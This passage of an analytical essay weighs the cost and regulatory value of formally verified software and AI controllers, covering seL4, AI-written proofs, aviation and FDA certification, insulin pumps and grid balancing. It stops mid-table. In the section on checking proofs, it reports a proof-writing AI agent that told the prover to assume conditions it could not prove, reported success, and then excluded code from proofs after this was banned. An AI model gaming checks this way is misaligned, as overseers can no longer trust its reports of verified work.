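The best historical record of how much work proofs take comes from ordinary software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) collected figures for eight verified systems. The one that took the most work was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. It has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. The team spent another nine on tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

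CompCert, a verified compiler, took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues think part of the reason is that a compiler's specification is short, since the compiled program has to behave as the original does. A kernel's correct behavior can't be specified as briefly. Controllers in complicated surroundings also need long specifications, so verifying them is likely to take more work.

seL4 and code compiled with CompCert both run a little slower than unverified alternatives. Sending a message between two programs took 227 processor cycles on seL4, 10% more than the 206 on a comparable unverified kernel. CompCert's code was 12% slower than code from the standard GCC compiler at a common optimisation setting. Proof doesn't slow code in itself, but programmers gain speed by adding shortcuts for common cases, and each shortcut needs its own proof.

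DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested what such proofs can achieve in its High-Assurance Cyber-Military Systems programme (HACMS). It hired a red team of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The hackers took control of a quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Researchers then replaced much of its software, ending up with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code was free of memory errors and would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team tried for another six weeks and could not break in.

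The researchers then made the test harder by adding an unverified camera application running on Linux, with seL4 separating it from the software that flew the quadcopter. Boeing did something similar with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. This time the red team began with full control of the Linux side. They destroyed the camera application in flight but could not affect anything else. In a separate flight test, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

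HACMS showed that a supplier can get much of the benefit by verifying a small part of a system and using it to contain the rest, which is also how runtime assurance works. But the programme tested security against remote attack and assumed that the hardware was correct. Its proofs were about code, not about how a learned controller behaves in bad weather.

Proof might pay for itself if it replaced evidence that regulated industries already have to produce. Fisher and colleagues write that aviation's process-based certification dramatically increases development costs, and that suppliers could redirect some of this effort to verification, perhaps even reducing the total. They don't measure a saving. *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026), a company announcement, reports that avionics and rail programmes have used AdaCore's proof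 tool SPARK Pro, but gives no figure for savings.

The seL4 team roughly estimated that certifying its kernel at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, would cost $87 million. The estimate applies an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line to the 8,700 lines the kernel then had. Twenty person-years of proof work would cost far less, but a supplier saves the difference only if the certifier accepts the proof in place of the usual evidence.

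### Delay and upkeep

Delay is harder to measure, because verified systems often come out on time but with features missing. After 16 months of work, the HACMS quadcopter had only about 80% of its original ability to follow GPS waypoints, but the helicopter flew 18 months earlier than planned. Fisher and colleagues expect time to market to matter less in safety-critical sectors than elsewhere. This is plausible while every supplier has to wait for the same regulator, but less so if an unverified rival can get approval sooner.

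A proof needs upkeep when the code changes. When the seL4 team added a faster way for programs to reply to messages, they changed less than 5% of the kernel's code, but proving it correct again took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Small local changes took much less effort. A controller's proof also needs upkeep when its code stays the same, because a worn motor or a windier corridor can make the model it relies on false.

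### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the cost of writing proofs by hand. AI suits this work because a proof checker rejects its mistakes. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the best models crossed a threshold in formal proof in late 2025.

The closest modern counterpart to the seL4 proof is a proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, using Claude Code to write the proofs. Even if both worked on it every day, that is less than one person-year, compared with eleven for seL4. The comparison is not exact. The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once and the code that starts the machine, which the original seL4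 proof left out. But it doesn't show that the kernel will always eventually respond, whereas the seL4 proof showed this for every request to the kernel.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus rent for some cloud computers. The subscription price probably understates the cost of the computing. At the rates that *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) gives for Claude Opus 4.6, the models' output and new input would have cost about $18,000, before counting the much larger amount of input reread from a cache. Even $18,000 is far less than the cost of a decade of expert labour. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* reports a cost of $139 for a proof of 1,938 lines.

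Maintaining the proof also took less work. Any edit to xv6 moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that mention them. The researchers updated the proof for new versions of the code 26 times, and a typical update took 35 minutes of the agent's time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the specification had also changed.

Several benchmarks and projects give success rates:

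- *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) gave agents 100 software proofs to complete. Without special tools they solved between 93 and 100. Claude Opus 5 solved all of them for $135, or 89 under stricter rules about what a proof may assume.
- *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) had agents write about 5,100 theorems for cryptographic code. On seven hard proofs, Opus 5 was about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.
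- Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 whole software projects, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. More capable models have come out since.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of the labour saved. At the German security company secunet, AI agents produced most of a 77,700-line collection of verified security software. One component needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer would have taken about six weeks to write and prove it by hand. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times, but calls this single comparison illustrative. Most of the collection is proven only to avoid errors such as reading outside its memory, which is a fairly weak guarantee. Only a few components are proven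 to compute the right answer.

All of these proofs are about software, but a verified controller also needs proofs about physics. An agent that writes proofs quickly doesn't reduce the number of patches a learned certificate needs, though it might write a better verifier. Runtime assurance should benefit sooner, since its monitor and switching logic are ordinary software.

### Checking what was proved

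Even when agents make proofs cheaper, people still have to check that the agents have proved the right thing. In one of Philipp's components, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof still passed, because no specification covered the order of the fields. The error was discovered only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with an independent implementation.

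The agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume conditions it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Some code has to be excluded, so Philipp could not ban that too, and a person had to check the exclusions.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of how easily people miss a bad specification. A program was supposed to find the elements that two lists share. Its specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers rated it as strong. But an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. The corridor specification has the same weakness, since a drone that never takes off stays within a metre of the centre line.

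World models need the same scrutiny. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model of the computer with existing implementations and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their disk model handled requests in order, but the disk they tested sometimes didn't. The official processor model, which came from the body that maintains the standard, also contained a bug. Engineers can test a processor as often as they like, but not a national power grid or a patient.

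Building the model also takes skill. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes a shield and connects it to standard training tools, so the user mainly has to supply a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer also automated the modeling for their small grid worlds, but for a realistic system somebody has to decide which details matter for safety.

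Much less needs to be audited than proved. The xv6 project contains about 1.6 million lines, but the meaning of its main theorem depends on only about 26,000, not counting standard libraries and the kernel itself. Most of the 26,000 describe the processor. Auditing all of them is still slow and requires experts. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has lowered the cost of producing proofs but not, by itself, the cost of establishing trust in them. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof gets easier, and part of ARIA's programme funds tools to help people examine them.

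AI can do some of the work of writing and checking specifications. *Specula* (2026) uses agents to write specifications of existing software. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Such a proof can't catch a specification that is wrong but possible to satisfy. Lahiri says only the user can judge whether a specification is right.

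### Is the gap closing?

Software proofs now take much less work to write and maintain, which should also reduce delays. But verified AI isn't necessarily catching up with unverified AI, because suppliers of unverified AI use the same AI models to write and test their products.

In the earlier example of the buyer's choice, if AI cuts the cost of proof from 10 to 1, the value of verified AI rises from 60 to 69. Its lead over present practice, worth 40, grows from 20 to 29, and its deficit against unverified AI, worth 100, shrinks from 40 to 31. But if the same progress also makes unverified AI 10% more valuable, the deficit rises to 41. Cheaper proofs can add at most the 10 they used to cost, while the value of unverified AI has no such limit. Falling proof costs therefore support the entry claim more than the offset claim.

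V can also improve. With runtime assurance, a supplier can put the newest unverified controller behind the same monitor and get most of its gains, as long as the monitor rarely intervenes. This works for a drone or a battery, but not for a general assistant, which has no specification for a monitor to enforce.

Proof still takes up most of the effort when agents build verified software. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the best agent typically finished its roughly 65 lines of code within 30 minutes, and by the end of the run had written more than 1,000 lines of proof. In five cases, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one because the simpler one was easier to prove correct. A rival who skipped the proofs would have finished sooner and could have kept the faster algorithm. For an expensive industrial controller, an extra hour of computing hardly matters, but the time experts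 spend auditing the model might.

*AI with Authority* argues that the tax has reversed. On this view, AI produces code faster than people can review it, so machine-checked proof is what makes the code usable, and a supplier who skips it is at a disadvantage. That may be right where customers insist on review. But Lahiri describes developers who accept AI-written code with little or no review, and for them proof is still an extra cost. Philipp's saving of 20 to 40 times doesn't settle this, because it compares proofs made with AI to proofs made by hand. To find out whether the gap is closing, someone would have to have the same agents build the same controller with and without a proof, and repeat the comparison as the models improve.

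## Do aviation and medical regulators ask for proof?

Cheaper proofs help a supplier only if somebody rewards it for having them. In the buyer's calculation, the reward came from a regulator that was much stricter with systems without proof. Aviation and medicine are the natural places to look for such a regulator, because regulators there can keep a product off the market until its maker supplies the evidence they want.

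### How aircraft software gets approved

Developers of aircraft software in the US and Europe follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have on a flight. At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, such as showing that the code matches its design, and their tests must cover more of the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
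|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage rule |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage rule |

At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. The developer needs one test where both conditions are true, one where the aircraft is low but its wheels are down, and one where its wheels are up but it is not low. If the warning sounds only in the first test, the tests have shown that each condition can change the outcome.

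DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, but the rules for the aircraft as a whole require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish that by testing. As with the drone's gusts, n hours without a failure support only a rate below about 3/n, so the test would have to last 3 billion hours. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the flying time of the world's jets at more than 75 million hours a year. At that rate, the whole fleet would need about 40 years. Regulators therefore check how carefully the developer worked, including whether every requirement leads to some code and every piece of code traces back to a requirement.

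DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits the standard's 2011 revision with making certification by proof possible, and points to two conditions. The method must be sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved. A developer who proves a property of the source code must also show that compiling preserved it, because the compiled program is what flies. One way to do this is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert.

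DO-333 allows proof but doesn't require it, so a developer who prefers testing can certify a flight control computer at level A without proving anything about it. Airbus had replaced some tests of small program units with proofs before DO-333 existed, which suggests that the option is useful to at least one large manufacturer. DO-333 also covers only whether software meets its requirements. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft covers whether a world model represents the wind correctly.

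### Why a neural network doesn't fit

These rules assume that people wrote down what the software should do and then wrote code to do it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain what goes wrong when the software learned its behaviour from data instead. They are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, who would have to get such a system certified.

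A neural network runs as a short loop of multiplications and additions. Nearly the same lines of code run for every input, so one test can cover 100% of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves. The behaviour depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can trace one weight out of 13,000 back to a requirement. Often there are few requirements to trace to anyway, because the developer chose a neural network for a task that was hard to specify. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies the same gap between code and requirements.

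Proof could fill part of this gap, since a verifier checks every input in a region, while a test checks only one. But DO-333 needs a requirement to prove, and nobody can state mathematically what a runway looks like to a camera. This should be less of a problem for verified controllers, since engineers already write specifications for them. They would still have to satisfy the soundness condition, and the errors in the neural network competition suggest that soundness can't be taken for granted.

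### EASA, the FAA and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree that the old rules don't cover learned software. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The two agencies have taken different approaches to replacing those methods.

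EASA is writing general guidance before approving many AI systems. In the second issue of its AI concept paper, from March 2024, it asks developers to document where their data came from, measure performance on independent data, test robustness and explain outputs to the people who rely on them. It also asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are numerical limits on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than it did in tests.

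A generalisation bound is the nearest thing to a guarantee in EASA's guidance, but it is much weaker than a barrier certificate. Developers who test a finished network on 10,000 independent examples can be 95% confident, by Hoeffding's inequality, that its true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This assumes that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test examples. A barrier certificate relies on the world model instead of a sample, so it can't miss a dangerous state in the model just because it is rare.

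Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only if they are below level B and trained offline on labelled examples. A network must meet the same requirements even if it is a small part of a larger system. They say EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable form of evidence. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied these methods to a network that estimates the remaining working life of a mechanical bearing. The proofs gave usable evidence for several objectives, including stability and robustness. The network's output goes to maintenance staff on the ground, so the project did not test formal methods on flight control.

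The European rules are still unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, in response to the EU AI Act. EASA expects the standards to keep safety at its current level. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and systems that can operate with nobody present.

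That month's draft widened the range of techniques, but EASA still has mostly empirical evidence in mind. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions the authorities could ask applicants about the system's intended use, the data behind it, whether validation covers abnormal and edge cases, what the human does, and how the operator will notice if performance degrades. EASA did not suggest asking for a proof, though one could help answer the question about robustness in abnormal and edge cases.

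The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Its leading example is a Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins picked it as a trial because a bad recommendation would do little harm, which put it at level D. The company described the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way of showing compliance that now applies to several kinds of equipment. The FAA made no concessions for the network's novelty and did not require a proof.

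The FAA also lists properties it wants developers to measure in the finished network, including precision, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Proof might fit this approach better than EASA's, because a verifier examines the finished network and can prove an upper limit on its sensitivity, whereas much of EASA's guidance covers how developers collect data and train the network.

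SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its draft standard, ED-324, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only systems up to level C that are trained offline on labelled examples. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on levels A and B.

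This is bad news for suppliers of verified controllers. Many of these controllers learn by reinforcement and would do jobs where a fault could bring down an aircraft, and both features put them outside the scope of the first issue. A certificate wouldn't change that, because the limits depend on how the network learned and how much harm it could do, regardless of the evidence supplied with it.

### Neural networks for collision avoidance

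Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells them to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice using a large table of numbers. The designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They assigned a large penalty to near-collisions and a small one to unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected total penalty for each action in each state.

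ACAS X has a world model and a precise objective, much as guaranteed safe AI requires, but regulators accepted it on evidence from simulation and flight testing. Katz and colleagues describe a long cycle in which developers simulated and adjusted the system, using air traffic models fitted to nine months of radar data. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version and then evaluated it in ordinary operations for nine months. The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Researchers have also applied formal methods to collision avoidance, but the international standard doesn't depend on their proofs.

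The drone version, ACAS Xu, gives advice on turning, and its table is too big for the computers on most aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put even a heavily reduced version at more than 2 gigabytes, while one of the latest flight management computers has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. These networks became one of the first serious test cases for neural network verification.

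The early proofs covered single pieces of advice. A verifier called Reluplex proved ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property in this literature is that the network's advice is to turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The aircraft can still collide even if such a property always holds, because safety depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft responds.

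Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole sequence. Their method starts from every near-collision position and works back one second at a time, finding the earlier positions that could have led there given the networks' advice. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. If the search runs out of earlier positions, the rounded system is safe. If it reaches a point beyond the system's range of about ten nautical miles, there is a path from a safe start to a near-collision.

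Bak and Tran found such paths in under a minute, and replaying them on the original networks without rounding also ended in near-collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when a network's command turned it back. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. These assumptions make the job easier than in real flight, so even a proof of safety under them would have left plenty of doubt, and the failures are hard to excuse.

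Random testing was much less effective at finding these cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, about 17 of 1.5 million simulated encounters ended in a near-collision (one in 88,000). When the altitude difference was changing, it took about 21 million encounters to find one. None of the failures found by random testing occurred at speeds close to the most extreme ones that the backward search found.

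Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system is safe when the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But those speeds are roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres an hour, faster than an airliner cruises, and the original networks failed at 964 feet per second. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so the table that the networks imitate may share some of the faults.

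Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center take a different approach called a safety net. They run the network at every point of the table's grid, compare its advice with the table's, and store the correct answer wherever the two differ. The system looks in the stored list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. For a table with a million entries, a network that gets 97% right leaves 30,000 to store. A smaller network needs a longer list, so the aim is to minimise their combined size. Their best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes, and the result was nearly a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

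The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, and an ordinary program can confirm this by checking each point, without reasoning about the network. Agreement isn't guaranteed between grid points, so a system in flight would have to round its inputs to the grid, as in Bak and Tran's version. An earlier safety net checked whole regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, so if the table would steer two aircraft together, the combined system would too. The tables in this work are simplified, and the full ones are up to 10,000 times larger.

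No neural version of ACAS X appears to have been certified. The table-based version for small drones has flown in tests, and its developers planned to test a neural one. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues claim in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* that networks like these cannot be certified for aircraft unless they are exhaustively verified to be safe. The bet on verified AI needs regulators to require exactly this, but so far it is the view of researchers who build verifiers. Katz and colleagues expect certification to need new processes that consider the whole system in which a network operates, and don't single out proof.

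Less critical cockpit software may be approved first. In *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, Warwick reported that the Swiss company Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a network that spots other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot of a small plane. That date was too optimistic, at least in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues later reported that EASA had yet to formally approve any learned system, and they expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

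### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized far more AI than aviation regulators have. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 devices on the agency's list as of September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None uses generative AI or a large language model.

A device can reach the US market by three main routes. Most go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk can ask for a De Novo classification, and the FDA then sets conditions that later devices of that kind have to meet. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually means clinical trials. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found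 that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices (96%) on an earlier version of the list had come through the 510(k) process.

None of these routes requires a formal proof. The FDA expects makers to verify and validate their software, but by that it means a documented programme of reviews and tests. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying that the listed devices had to pass "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", which included whether the studies behind them were diverse enough. Under the 510(k) process, a maker also compares its device with an existing product that almost certainly had no proof, so offering one is unlikely to help much.

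It would be hard to prove most of these devices safe anyway. A study that classified every device on the list up to the end of 2025 found that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely heavily on images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. As with the runway in the camera image, people can recognise a tumour on a scan but can't define it mathematically. Researchers can prove that small changes to one scan don't change a network's answer, but not that the answer was right.

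Since a change in the law in December 2022, makers have also been able to submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make (such as retraining on more data), how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. This helps makers of unverified AI, but it could also suit a verified controller. The maker could promise to install a new version only if a checker accepts its certificate, which is a stricter and faster test than a new round of trials.

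### Insulin pumps

Closed-loop insulin pumps are the medical devices most like the controllers in the proofs. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the insulin dose. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death within hours, and too little damages the body over years. The specification is short, since doctors want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre for most of the day. Physiologists have modelled glucose and insulin with differential equations for decades.

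The FDA has even accepted a world model as evidence. In 2008 it agreed that developers could test closed-loop controllers on a simulator with 300 virtual patients, built by the universities of Virginia and Padua, instead of running trials on dogs and pigs. This got controllers into human studies faster, but the FDA still wanted trials on people before it would let anyone sell a pump.

The first of these hybrid systems, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, received premarket approval in September 2016. It was a hybrid because patients still had to enter their meals into the pump. The FDA relied on a trial in which 123 participants used the system for three months after two weeks without automatic control, and it required Medtronic to run another study after the pump went on sale. The 670G also had a fallback much like those in runtime assurance. When sensor readings looked unreliable, it switched to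 a fixed low dose for a limited time and then returned control to the patient.

Tandem's Control-IQ followed in December 2019 through the De Novo route, which let later controllers of the same kind use the 510(k) process. Its main evidence was *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019). Time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% for the 112 patients who used the system and stayed at 59% for the 56 in the control group. No patient in either group had a serious episode of low blood sugar.

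A trial of that size is good evidence of benefit but weaker evidence about rare harms. The 112 patients used the system for a total of about 56 years with no serious episodes, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one episode per 19 patient-years. That rate could still mean many episodes among the hundreds of thousands of people who use a pump on the market. Data collected after the pump goes on sale narrow the estimate. A proof could in principle rule out a class of overdoses before the first sale, but only for patients whose bodies behave as the model allows. Exercise, illness, alcohol and a bent tube all change how insulin works, so a sound model would have to allow for wide variation, which would make the pump cautious. Regulators therefore have a reason to prefer trials even here, where proof is more feasible than in most of medicine.

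### Trials, supervision and mileage

For systems that nobody can specify, the best available evidence is usually a large trial. In the Swedish mammography trial, about 106,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk and one radiologist read most of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) gives the full results. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the standard group, and the AI-supported group had no more false alarms. In the interim results, AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

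The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, the trial's closest measure of harm, was 12% lower with AI. Such cancers are rare, so the difference was not statistically significant even with 106,000 women. The software was already legally on the European market, so the trial wasn't a condition of sale. Its main audience was the people who run screening programmes. Buyers can be harder to convince than regulators, and these buyers wanted evidence on patient outcomes.

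Utah regulators are relying on supervision. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets Nolla Health's AI write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

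The samples in this scheme are small. If none of the first 100 patients gets a harmful prescription, the state can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful prescriptions is below about 3%. After 500 patients with none, the bound falls to about 0.6%. Those rates would be unacceptable for an aircraft, but the worst likely result here is a rash. Most of the safety comes from restricting the AI to a short list of creams, and that restriction is enforced from outside the AI. The monitor on the drone works the same way, but it limits distance.

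Driverless taxis reached American roads in a similar way. No federal agency approves a car before sale, and California grants permits in stages, from testing with a safety driver to carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The evidence for their safety is statistical. Kusano and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Most of those miles came after August 2023, when California let the company charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, so the statistics helped the taxis stay on the road more than they helped them get permission. The mileage is also too low to show much about deaths. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that showing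 by mileage alone that a system is no worse would take about 275 million miles without a fatality.

### What the rules keep out

None of these regulators requires a mathematical proof that a learned system is safe. Aviation comes closest to rewarding one, because DO-333 lets a developer replace some tests with proofs, and that option could become more attractive as AI makes proofs cheaper. The FDA relies on comparison with existing devices and, where the risk is high, on clinical trials. Utah relies on doctors, and California relies on staged permits and crash records.

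Aviation does have a bar, but not one that supports the entry claim. For the most critical functions, Europe's guidance and the draft joint standard exclude learned components, with or without a certificate. This removes both U and V from the buyer's calculation, so the airline keeps its present practice. The joint committee may eventually open levels A and B to networks that come with proofs, and it has a reason to because testing to one failure in a billion hours is difficult, but it hasn't agreed to do so.

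Until then, a supplier could sell the parts that aren't learned, such as a monitor and a backup controller. DO-178C and DO-333 already cover this kind of ordinary software at every level. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the US government, assessed this kind of runtime assurance as a way to limit the risks of learned systems, but concluded that aviation still needs new standards and certification processes for AI. It is unclear whether a certified monitor would allow the network it monitors to count as less critical. If it did, the network would need no proof, and any AI company could make it.

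Medicine also has a regulatory bar that keeps general-purpose AI off the FDA's list, but 1,614 narrower systems have met it without proofs. The bar would not protect a maker of verified insulin pumps from its closest rivals, which are pumps that have already passed trials and been on sale for years. The maker would have to run its own trials as well as pay for the proof.

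## Would a power grid operator buy a verified controller?

Makers of avionics and insulin pumps have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell. Power grids have regulators too, but these mostly supervise a single buyer, the system operator, whose engineers choose the control room's tools. In Great Britain the buyer is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body that took over the job from National Grid in October 2024.

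### What a grid operator does

Generation has to match demand at every moment. When it falls short, the spinning machines on the grid slow down and the frequency drops below 50 hertz. NESO's *Balancing costs* lists six requirements the operator must meet. Three concern the physical limits of the network: lines must not overheat, voltages must stay within bounds, and the system must remain stable after a disturbance. The operator also needs reserve (spare power for breakdowns and forecasting errors), response (power that reacts to the frequency within seconds) and a way to restart the grid after a blackout.

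Operators also follow the N−1 rule, which says that the grid must survive the sudden loss of any one component. The largest loss Britain plans for is 1,800 megawatts (MW). If nothing reacted, the frequency would at first fall by

50 × ΔP / (2E) hertz per second

where ΔP is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If E is 120,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 1,800 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.375 hertz per second. It would pass 49.5 hertz, the normal legal minimum, after 1.3 seconds.

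Nobody in a control room can react that fast, so batteries and generators measure the frequency themselves and adjust their output by a fixed rule. A learned controller has little to add there, but it could contribute more to slower work. Within each half hour, engineers choose which power stations and batteries to turn up or down, and they adjust voltages. A day ahead, they forecast demand, buy reserve and simulate the loss of each component in turn.

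### Dalrymple's case

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) argues that operators keep wide margins because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout. They keep gas plants running at part load and turn away wind power they could have used. An AI controller with a proof that voltages and reserves would stay within set limits could run the grid closer to its real limits. After installation, a monitor would check that the grid still matched the model.

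Suppose two identical lines can each carry 1,000 MW. Under the N−1 rule they may carry only 1,000 MW between them, because either line might fail and leave the other with the whole flow. If an automatic system can disconnect 500 MW of wind farms the instant a line fails, the pair can carry 1,500 MW, because the surviving line is left with only 1,000 MW. A faster and more reliable controller could recover this kind of idle capacity across a grid.

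But only part of the margin exists because the grid's limits are hard to compute. The rest exists because some facts are unknown, such as what a million rooftop solar panels will do when the voltage rises. A sound world model has to allow for all the possibilities, so the proven controller would be cautious too.

### How much money is at stake?

Dalrymple puts the cost of balancing the British grid at over £3 billion a year, whereas ARIA gave £7 billion "over 2022/3". Dalrymple's figure is much closer to the operator's own, which was £3.8 billion for 2022–23. ARIA cites no source, but it probably mistook a two-year total for a single year's. The Nuclear Industry Association, using the operator's data, counted £4.19 billion in 2022 and £2.85 billion in 2023, a total of £7.04 billion. On the thesis's 5% test, the operator's figure would match unconstrained AI worth £76 billion a year, instead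 of the £140 billion implied by ARIA's figure.

Energy Jobline's *ESO* gives the operator's spending totals up to March 2024, and pv magazine gives the next year's. The latest total is in NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report Reported Metrics Annex* (2026). *Grid lock* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports how much of it NESO spent because power lines were full.

| Year to March | Total balancing cost | Spent because lines were full |
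|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.1 billion | |
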